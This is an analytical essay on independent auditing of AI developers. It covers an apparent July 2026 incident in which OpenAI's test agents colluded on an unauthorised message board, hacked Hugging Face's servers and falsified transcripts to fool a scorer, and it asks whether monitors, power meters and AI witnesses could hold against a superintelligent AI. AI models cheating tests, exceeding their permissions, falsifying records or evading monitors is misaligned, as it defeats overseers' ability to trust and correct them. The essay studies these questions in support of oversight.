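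The closest equivalent to the colleges' visits would be for a regulator to hire a second firm to confirm a random fifth of companies' cash balances, using bank addresses the firm had found itself. PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's working papers, which is more like reading the pollution auditor's notes than taking another sample, so a convincing forgery in the file may deceive them too. A second firm could still write to the wrong respondent, such as Wirecard's trustee. It could also become corrupt, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge the colleges might over a period longer than their two-year study.

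Random assignment would also need longer appointments, because a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year, which fits the Italian evidence about new auditors. They add that large audit firms may have more of a reputation to protect than Gujarat's small ones, but doubt that this is enough without regulation. Enron would have found it much harder to have Bass removed if it had neither chosen nor paid its auditor. But his colleagues would still have needed a way to learn about the Chewco letter from the people hiding it.

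## Audits of AI developers that rest on the developer's own evidence

An outsider who wants to check what a company's AI systems have done usually has to ask the company for the records, much as Andersen had to ask Enron for the Chewco papers. The company can choose which records to show, and a capable AI system may also be able to alter them first. An honest company would then unknowingly pass on false evidence, as Peregrine's accountants did with Wasendorf's forged bank statements. An audit of an AI developer therefore has to cover both the company and its AI systems.

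Both problems arose in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can take actions on a computer, such as running commands, without a person approving each one. The attack is an unusually good test case because Hugging Face had its own records and OpenAI let outside researchers examine some of OpenAI's records.

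### The victim's log

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI must exploit flaws in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the task required, and that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board on one of its servers to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

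Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events in its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it.

OpenAI took longer to find out that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it identified an attack on its own servers. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents.

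OpenAI would probably have discovered its role soon anyway, since its own investigation had found the credentials. But by then Hugging Face, the victim, had published an account based on its own log, which OpenAI could not edit or withhold. The log was a source of evidence independent of OpenAI, as Bank of America's ledger was independent of Parmalat.

The log had limits as evidence because the agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, which might have let them tamper with records there. Hugging Face also had to guess at the agents' purpose. In a later technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*), the company said it had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI had the best evidence of motive, which was the reasoning that the agents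 had written down as they worked. Wijk and colleagues could read this reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

### The records OpenAI supplied

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to carry out the outside investigation. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood researches AI safety. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff extracted it.

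OpenAI first gave the auditors about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in. A selection like this can mislead even when made in good faith, because it misses any agent that contributed to the attack without leaving the signs staff searched for.

The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by using a copy of the message board, which OpenAI had also given them. They drew 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for agents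 that the search had missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then used a simpler rule to collect a larger set, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the set, including 93 to the exact action that posted the message.

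Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one miss in 100, agents outside the set could have written up to about 4.7% of messages at the usual 95% confidence limit. Either claim puts the share much higher than 30%. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity because many lacked some entries.

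This is how an auditor looks for omissions, starting from a separate list and checking whether each item appears in the company's records. But OpenAI also supplied the list, which weakens the check. Hugging Face's log would be a better starting point because OpenAI would have had no influence over a sample drawn from it. If the investigators drew 300 random actions from the log and found all of them in OpenAI's transcripts, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the logged actions were missing.

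Some smaller checks used outside evidence. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not restore them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. They then picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the true times, most of which were within a few minutes of the estimates.

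### Records the AI could change

On their last visit, the investigators found that an agent had falsified some of the recorded actions or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the larger set.

Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, apparently meant to help fool the automated scorer rather than people. They acknowledged that a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts between the crude tests and perfect concealment. This argument is reasonable for agents that were discussing their progress on a board the investigators could read, but it would be weaker for an AI that had practised somewhere else.

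The agents could also have deleted messages from the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator control of the system that held it. The investigators never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and thought the agents had little reason to, but they could not rule it out. The agents could therefore have caused errors in both the transcripts and the list that the investigators used to check them.

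| Evidence | Who supplied it | Who might have altered it | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the attack | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, or the agents while they controlled its servers | OpenAI's transcripts |
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | OpenAI or the agents | Hugging Face's log, but only for the attack |
| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | OpenAI or the agents | The transcripts, which also came from OpenAI |

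OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But even an honest company can destroy evidence while trying to contain an incident. According to Willison, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and on 4 July their activity overloaded a server and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, fixed the flaw and deleted the messages. Deleting them was a sensible way to stop other agents from using them, but unless OpenAI kept a copy, it also lost some of the best evidence of how the behaviour had started.

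OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Like the gaps in EY's files, this admission is more credible than a claim in the company's favour would be.

### The model that read the evidence

The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in full. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If they averaged three million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to finish them.

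GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, and OpenAI provided the usage, worth about $400,000, for free. But Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. An unreleased research model ran the rest.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol review the incident again, it suggested that its first analysis might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Sol also missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators never caught Sol lying,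 but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Using a model from another developer would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Hugging Face had done this in its own investigation because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. It ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. OpenAI's investigators might have done the same without sending the transcripts outside the company. GLM-5.2 could have been less accurate than Sol, but people could have concentrated on the transcripts where the two models' results differed.

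People would also need to read some transcripts chosen at random, since two models can make the same mistake. If an AI analyst misdescribes 5% of transcripts, a person who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. This works only if the person reads the original transcripts, because the summaries alone would not show what the model left out.

### What OpenAI controlled

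OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions about the models and their behaviour, including one OpenAI had asked to add. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. The agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July was also out of scope.

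These limits left some of OpenAI's claims untested. OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. They did think that OpenAI's filters for hacking requests, which the company had switched off for the tests, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

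In a July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. Their work could fill some of the gaps, but a developer's statement that an expert is checking its account is weaker evidence than the expert's own findings.

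OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. For example, it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access, and they stated on the first page that, in their view, OpenAI had made no important undisclosed cuts. This protects readers reasonably well against hidden cuts, as long as they trust the investigators.

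Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, whereas the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories for fees. METR still depends on AI developers for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR needs good relationships with AI companies to do its work, and that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

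Readers debated the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* under a copy posted on the forum LessWrong. One argued against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the result and refuse to let the investigators back. Another answered complaints about the narrow scope by noting that OpenAI had invited the investigators to return twice when the first records proved inadequate. The critics are right about the terms of the investigation, but OpenAI also gave the investigators the data that showed its first selection was incomplete, which a company intent on a cover-up would have been unlikely to do.

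The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI had obvious reasons to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but this prevented anyone outside from repeating the behaviour under controlled conditions. Such a test would have been the equivalent of the colleges' re-measurements in Gujarat.

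### Claims with no outside victim

The attack left traces on Hugging Face's servers. Most of what happens inside an AI developer leaves no such record with another company, so outsiders have no comparable log to check when a developer says that AI is speeding up its research.

Public tests show rapid progress in AI. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Outsiders can rerun tests like these if they have access to the model. But *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, argues that public tests can't show the effect of AI on AI development itself, which can be seen only in direct evidence from companies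 like Anthropic. That is probably true, but it leaves the company as the only source of evidence about its own progress.

The evidence is weaker still if the developer's own model does the measuring. Suppose an AI led 100 of a company's 1,000 research tasks, and the company asks the AI to identify which ones it led. The AI correctly identifies 90% of them but also wrongly labels 10% of the other tasks as AI-led. It therefore reports 90 + 90 = 180 tasks, or 18% instead of the true 10%. If the true share later doubles to 20%, the reported share rises only to 26%. Both reported shares are too high, but the reported share grows by less than half while the true share doubles, so self-rating can understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

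An outsider could correct the figure by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks. The sample would provide estimates of how often the AI recognises work it led (the detection rate) and how often it wrongly takes the credit (the false-credit rate). Then:

True share = (reported share − false-credit rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-credit rate)

With the numbers above, the corrected figure is (18% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 10%. The outsider would have to draw the sample from a complete list of tasks and read the underlying work, including any failed attempts. If the company chose the sample or supplied only the AI's summaries, the corrected figure could be as misleading as the original. The company would also need to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the rating model, because a new model might make different mistakes.

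### Wider access and the objections to it

METR had proposed a more regular system before it finished its work at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

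A forgery in the file could deceive someone reviewing the company's finished investigation, just as it could deceive a PCAOB inspector. But someone conducting the investigation can decide which records to ask for. At OpenAI, that made the difference between seeing about 30% of the relevant activity and seeing more than 90%.

Developers have understandable reasons to limit access, including the time it takes to collect data. In the OpenAI case, the investigators proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. Yet by 15 August it had produced a set that was narrower than the original request but nearly complete for the period under investigation. A delay of less than two weeks seems worthwhile to find out that agents had falsified some of the records.

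A more serious objection is that the transcripts and the details of how OpenAI trained and ran its models could help competitors. OpenAI dealt with this by letting the investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises and restricting what they could publish. This protects trade secrets while letting the auditor see the evidence, but it gives the company some control over what the public learns. A third party, rather than the company, could settle disputes over redactions.

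Security concerns should limit what auditors can do as well as what they can read. Giving every auditor permanent access to a developer's servers would give criminals new ways to get in. Read-only access on the developer's premises carries less risk, and most audits would not need a copy of the model. An auditor who needs to run a dangerous model could use a computer with no network connection.

Few research groups could pay for $400,000 of AI analysis in six days, but if the developer pays, the auditor depends on its generosity. One alternative, modeled on the central fund in Gujarat, is for all developers to pay into a pool and for someone else to choose the auditors.

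None of these arrangements helps if a developer can decline to be investigated. One of the commenters on LessWrong suggested that once an incident reaches a set level of severity, the law should require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR worries that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, but that matters much less if the law requires access. Developers would then be tempted to record less or to classify an incident as minor, so the law would also have to specify which logs they must keep.

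A developer could also send copies of those logs to an outside organisation as its agents work, much as banks sent daily reports to regulators after Peregrine. With such copies, OpenAI's clean-up on 4 July would not have destroyed the only record of the agents' messages, and agents that later gained control of its servers could not have rewritten the entries already sent. The outside copy would still be wrong if an agent falsified an entry before it was sent.

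## Whether an independent channel can exist against a superintelligent counterparty

People worked out what OpenAI's agents had done in July 2026 partly because Hugging Face kept its own log of the attack. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person at nearly every task, might leave no such log. Suppose it has agreed with humans that it may run a set of computers for medical research but must not use them, or any others, to train a more powerful AI. The humans need to check whether it is keeping the agreement.

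Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so no experiment can settle whether an auditor could have a source of evidence independent of one. The nearest evidence comes from proposals for governments to check each other's AI projects, from measurements of today's chips and models, and from mathematics.

### What made the bank's reply useful

Bank of America's reply in December 2003 exposed Parmalat's missing billions because four conditions held. The bank kept its own record of its accounts, Parmalat did not control how the reply was delivered, the auditor could understand it, and the bank had no reason to lie for Parmalat. These conditions are an inference from the fraud cases, not an established test, but each failed in at least one of them. Wirecard's auditor relied on a trustee instead of the bank that kept the ledger. Peregrine's founder intercepted the confirmation letters. Truthful answers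 to narrow questions would have misled Enron's auditor, and bank staff lied about Longtop.

Banks keep ledgers to know what they owe, electricity companies meter data centres to bill them, and chipmakers record what they sell. These records would be good evidence against an AI as long as people or simple machines kept them. If the AI also ran the electricity company's software, it would be writing the record people used to check it. So the first condition may depend less on how intelligent the AI is than on how much work humans have handed over to it.

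The route the evidence takes is easier to attack. Peregrine's founder needed a post office box, but an AI that ran the networks could alter every electronic message between a meter and the people reading it. It could also imitate the voice of an engineer who phoned to confirm the figure. An inspector could still read a dial and bring the number back on paper, which would be slow but may be enough, since an answer about compliance may need only a few digits. The AI would then have to tamper with the dial or win over the inspector.

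The third condition was easy to meet at a bank, where a balance is one number in a familiar currency. But an AI could accurately report every number it had computed, and people might still have no idea what it was planning.

Some bank employees help customers deceive auditors even though they risk prison. A superintelligent AI could offer a human witness larger bribes, make worse threats, or make more persuasive arguments than any fraudster has. An AI witness might be no safer, because it could have the same goals as the AI it was watching, especially if the two shared a design.

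Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is mostly about governments that might cheat on a treaty, but an appendix briefly considers whether checks could withstand a superintelligent AI. They cite a security study in which the most dangerous attackers are roughly equivalent to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. They suggest that once AI reaches the level of human experts, a top-priority state operation could look more like 100,000 AIs. A superintelligence might also break the cryptography that protects the checks, or invent a way to make chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. They conclude that designing checks now to withstand such an AI is "likely futile".

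Their pessimism is reasonable but broad. It covers locks and codes, which a cleverer opponent is more likely to break, but also some mathematical tests that cleverness doesn't help an opponent pass.

### When one event corrupts every channel

Inspectors would probably use several channels, so that the AI had to corrupt all of them. Suppose there are k channels and the AI captures each one independently with probability c. Suppose also that some single event, such as a flaw in software they all use, gives it every channel at once with probability q. Then:

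P(every channel fails) = q + (1 − q)c^k

The first term is the chance of the shared event. If that event does not happen, which has probability 1 − q, the AI has to capture the channels one by one. The table uses invented numbers, with c at 10%:

| Number of channels | No shared event | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

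With three channels, a 5% chance of a shared event that defeats all of them raises the risk of total failure from 0.1% to about 5.1%. Adding three more channels would barely reduce that risk, but cutting the chance of a shared event from 5% to 1% would reduce it by nearly four-fifths. Inspectors in this position should spend their money on keeping the existing channels separate.

The formula leaves out events that corrupt some channels and not others. It also treats q as a fixed chance, like the chance of a flood, but an intelligent opponent would search for whatever the channels had in common. Here, q is the probability that a shared weakness exists and that the AI can find and use it. We cannot estimate q from past cases, because nobody would have recorded a failure in which an AI captured every channel.

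*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for several channels. It describes six "largely independent" layers of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If each layer failed independently 10% of the time, all six would fail together one time in a million.

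Against a superintelligent AI, the six layers would probably be much less independent. All three technical layers need computers to analyse what they collect, so an AI that had compromised those computers could corrupt the results of all three. Baker and colleagues propose small computer clusters that both sides can secure, but they list building these clusters as unfinished work.

The layers that rely on people share a different weakness. Baker and colleagues point out that how well whistleblowing works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A government that secretly trains an AI needs engineers, any of whom might talk, but an AI that ran its own data centre might need no human accomplices. Whistleblowing and interviews would then both fail, even if the AI deceived nobody. This extends their argument to an opponent they did not design the layers for, since they were mainly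 concerned with states.

A cheat can also choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 99% of false reports about known computers but only 40% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would build one. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole system of checks by its weakest part.

### Counting chips

An AI needs chips to run, and a chip's location is a physical fact that persuasion cannot change. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could track these chips. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre or, as a last resort, stop production.

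Inspectors can count the existing chips they are shown, but they also have to know that there are no others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that power level and missed all four below it. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding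 it.

Small sites matter because they could work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 chips split among 20 sites of 5,000, with each site drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They recommend following the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

The amount of computing that counts as dangerous may also fall as methods improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that if it did, inspectors would lose track of hidden chips first. A superintelligent AI is the party most likely to find such improvements. A million missing chips might be tolerable in a treaty between governments today but far too many in an agreement with an AI that could do the same work with a thousandth of the hardware.

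### Measuring power

At a known site, inspectors could put a meter on the power cable and compare the reading with the work the AI declares. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computing such a meter could miss. The comparison is difficult because the energy a chip uses for one operation varies with the numbers it is multiplying, the format they are stored in and the chip's voltage.

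On the Nvidia A100 chips that were measured, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. Inspectors would have to allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation, but a cheat could run it on 1.10. The remaining 1.09 picojoules would be enough for about two hidden operations, as long as the chip had time to run them. More energy is available because the inspectors do not know exactly how much power the chip draws for overheads.

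The table gives their upper limit on hidden work as a share of everything the chip could have done at full speed in its declared format. Each row adds to what the inspectors know or assume in the row above:

| Besides reading the meter, the inspectors | Hidden work could be up to |
|---|---|
| Know the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Re-run the declared work to measure its energy cost | 34% |
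| Assume that the hidden work resembles two AI workloads measured in the study | 7.1% |
| Assume that the chip's overheads were those of a chip in use | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a format that the chip processes twice as fast. It is a worst case, partly because the least demanding operations in the experiment were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran disguised workloads, they still managed to hide 41%.

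The lower figures depend on conditions that may not hold. Re-running the work helps only if the inspectors can also observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for this is ready for use. Without one, the limit stays near 100%. The third row depends on an assumption about what the cheat is computing, which a superintelligent AI could change. All the figures assume that the declared work actually ran and that nobody has tampered with the meter.

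In the first row of the table, most of the uncertainty is about how much energy the declared work uses. In the last row, about 70% comes from the chip's overheads. A chip without power has neither source of uncertainty, so an agreement could instead require the AI to leave a site switched off, though Kimpson and colleagues do not propose this. A correct reading of zero would then mean that there was no energy for hidden work. Inspectors would still have to make sure they had found every cable and battery.

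A power meter might reveal what kind of computing took place, rather than how much. When thousands of chips train one AI, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. In five-minute samples, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training and gave false alarms in 1% of samples without training.

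The three researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The best one hid up to 73% of the samples, but the detector still caught, within a day, 87% of the training runs that used it. In a separate experiment with a very small model, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for training. Having to use twice as many chips would make a cheat easier for inspectors to find. But the results cover only the disguises the researchers thought of. They acknowledge, for instance, that an operator could use batteries to smooth out the power drawn from the grid, and that their method does not cover training without a regular rhythm.

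*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) contains the closest parallel to a forged bank letter. Its experiment used a sensor clamped around a single chip's power supply. Inspectors first record the chip doing permitted work, then raise an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. With a good reference recording, the system caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

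But the operator's own chip produces the reference recording. Kimpson tested what happens if some training takes place while the inspectors are recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work made the system miss every instance of one kind of hidden training. The system raised no extra alarms and still passed a test with openly run training. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. Leaving a permitted activity out of the recording caused a loud failure instead, with almost constant alarms.

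The sensor belonged to the inspectors throughout, and the operator never touched it. But the corrupted system compared two things that both came from the operator's side, much as Wirecard adjusted its books to match the trustee's letters. A channel is therefore independent only if the standard of comparison is independent too. Inspectors could record the permitted work on their own chips, but they would then have to allow for differences between those chips and the operator's.

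### Other AIs as witnesses

If people cannot follow what a superintelligent AI is doing, another AI might be able to. To be a useful witness, the second AI would have to notice a violation and be willing to report it.

Today's models give some evidence about the first requirement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that three developers' models made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 means the errors moved exactly together and 0 means they were unrelated. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

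By a standard formula for averaging equally accurate estimates, k witnesses whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent witnesses, and a hundred to only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Some of the correlation may come from the questions, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Applying 0.77 directly to the detection of cheating would therefore be a mistake.

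Choosing witnesses from different developers should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a base architecture. But it also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend as capability increases, and its preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity. Choosing a more capable witness would then make it harder to fool but more likely to share the blind spots of the AI it is watching.

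None of these studies tested whether one AI would lie to protect another. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant, because the agents cooperated without OpenAI's permission. But those agents had similar tasks, and a witness could have a different one. Its builders could reward it for reporting violations and test it with staged ones, much as the colleges in Gujarat checked the pollution auditors. This would give the witness a reason to be honest only if it could not tell staged violations from real ones, and an AI clever enough to catch a superintelligence might well be able to tell them apart.

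### Checking a stronger party's mathematics

Some mathematical claims, unlike a bank letter, can be checked without trusting the source. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. The verifier chooses its questions at random, in a way that makes it very likely to catch a prover defending a false claim.

One of the simplest examples is a test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up most of the computing in modern AI. Suppose an AI claims that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier does the following:

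1. Toss a coin for each column of C and write the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject the claim if the two answers differ.

The answers always match if C is correct, but match at most half the time if it is wrong. This limit holds because changing the coin toss for a wrong entry's column from 0 to 1, with all the other tosses fixed, changes the difference between the two answers by the size of the error. The answers can therefore match for at most one of the two values of that toss.

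Take a small case:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 2], true product = [4 4; 10 8]

The semicolons separate the rows. Suppose the AI claims that the last entry is 9 instead of 8. With r = (1, 1), the verifier gets (8, 18) from A and B but (8, 19) from the claimed product, so it rejects the claim. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and the false claim passes. The verifier catches the error whenever the second toss is a 1, which is half the time.

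Each check uses a new set of coin tosses, so a false product passes 20 checks with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 checks take about 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the trillion needed to compute the product by the ordinary method.

This argument does not depend on how intelligent the AI is, so a superintelligence that submits a false product is no more likely to pass than a simple program that submits the same one. Two of the four conditions for a bank's reply are also unnecessary here, since the check works even if the AI delivers the proof itself and has every reason to lie.

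The guarantee holds only if the AI commits to its answer before it learns the coin tosses. Otherwise, it could construct an error that those tosses miss. The tosses therefore have to come from a source the AI cannot predict or influence. Twenty checks on a matrix of that size need 200,000 tosses, which would take one person about 56 hours at one toss per second. The verifier also needs a computer that the AI has not compromised, though an ordinary one would be fast enough. The test assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips usually round their results, so a verifier of real AI work would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

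More powerful proofs use two or more provers. The verifier asks one prover a long series of questions, asks another for a small part of the same answers, and compares them, much as a police officer interviews two suspects in separate rooms. Neither suspect knows what the other has been asked, so they struggle to keep an invented story consistent. The method fails if they can talk during the interviews.

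Two copies of the same AI could in principle serve as the provers, since the mathematics allows provers to agree on a strategy beforehand as long as they cannot communicate once the questions start. Isolation may be easier to achieve than the different goals and blind spots that AI witnesses would need, but inspectors would have to be sure that the copies were isolated.

Even a perfect proof covers only the data that go into it. An AI could prove that a log of a million computing jobs adds up to less than the agreed limit, and the proof would still be valid if the AI had left a job out of the log. Wirecard's transaction records had a similar weakness, since they could match the partners' statements and still be false.

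Existing proposals for proving what an AI computed have this limit. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass some proofs that an AI answered a question as declared. They also note that proofs of useful work establish only a minimum amount of declared work. Enforcing a ban on secret training requires evidence that no work went undeclared.

### When the AI controls the sensors

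Someone has to connect the data to the world, usually with cameras, meters or people. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe what could go wrong if an AI can reach those too. They imagine training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then using its predictions to find actions that lead to futures that look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was happening.

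The model might contain the information that somebody tampered with the camera, because it needs this to predict the picture. The problem is getting the model to report it. ARC, the research centre that published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

The obvious approach, training the AI on questions whose answers people already know, gives them no reason to expect an honest AI. Suppose one AI trained this way reports what it has worked out about the world, and another reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. As long as the cameras are accurate, both give the same answers and get full marks. They differ only when the cameras are wrong and the people marking the answers don't know it.

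A picture from a camera that an AI has tampered with is not evidence for or against what it shows, like a bank letter that a fraudster can always forge. Adding cameras doesn't help if the AI can tamper with them all.

A solution would be more useful than any number of meters, because the inspectors could use the AI's own knowledge as evidence. The equivalent at Parmalat would have been reading the finance chief's mind in 1999. The inspectors would still need an independent channel to be sure that they were examining the AI that was actually running, with tools it had not altered.

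*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), which builds on this work, also mentions proposals to have AIs compete in debates before human judges. Debate might help people understand a complicated answer, but it needs at least one AI that gains from exposing the other, which brings back the problem of finding an honest witness.

### The case that a channel could exist

The best hope is an agreement about something physical and simple. Inspectors would count the AI's chips and install meters before it became superintelligent. The AI would stay on known sites, where rotating staff would record the meter readings on paper. Unused sites would stay switched off. If the AI had to show that it had done a calculation correctly, inspectors would use random checks that do not depend on trusting it.

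A superintelligent AI would still need electricity, and it could not make a false product true. Its inspectors would need to know whether a building was drawing power, which they could read from a meter, but they would not need to understand the AI's plans. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat cutting the power to a monitored site as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt.

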